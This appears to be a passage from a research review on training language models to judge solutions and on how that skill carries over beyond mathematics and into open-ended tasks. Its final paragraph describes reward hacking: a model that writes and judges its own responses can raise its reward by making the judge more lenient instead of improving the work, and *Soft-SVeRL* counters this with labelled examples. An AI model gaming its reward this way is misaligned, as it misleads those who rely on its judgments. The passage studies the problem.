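Training on final answers did not teach models to judge proofs, which suggests that judging skill does not carry over automatically even within mathematics. Skill learned from training on verdicts may carry over better. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only to judge solutions from other models. It learned from mathematics problems to check solutions forwards and backwards and to run short programs for calculations.

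The trained judge also did better outside mathematics. Its score rose from 57% to 71% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and from 40% to 66% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Some of this improvement may come from the checking procedure and the tools, which the original model did not use. The trained judge also wrote about three times as much text per verdict on average. More importantly, programming problems and factual questions still have checkable answers, so these results don't show whether the improvement extends to tasks without them.

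The evidence for open-ended tasks is much thinner. DeepSeek-V3.2 detected unsupported claims in summaries better with reasoning than without it, but this was the same model run in two ways, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of training. Lee and colleagues also studied arguments about debatable statements, such as whether to prohibit flag burning. When reasoning models commented favorably on their own points, people had tended to rate similar arguments as stronger. Points the models doubted tended to be weaker. In mathematics and science, 78% of the steps that the models commented on favorably were correct, compared with 46% of those they commented on negatively. The models' remarks therefore carry some information about quality in both settings. However, the models may favor some arguments because they are familiar, and people may also rate familiar arguments highly.

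Training on open-ended tasks brings back the problem of a judge that learns to approve responses too readily. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses one model to write responses and to judge them against a checklist. Because both jobs share the same parameters, training can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient without improving the responses. To counter this, *Soft-SVeRL* also trains the judge on labelled examples and penalizes it for approving items that a response fails. Examples are easy to label when the item is whether a response includes a date, but labels for whether a story's ending is convincing have to come from readers, who may disagree.
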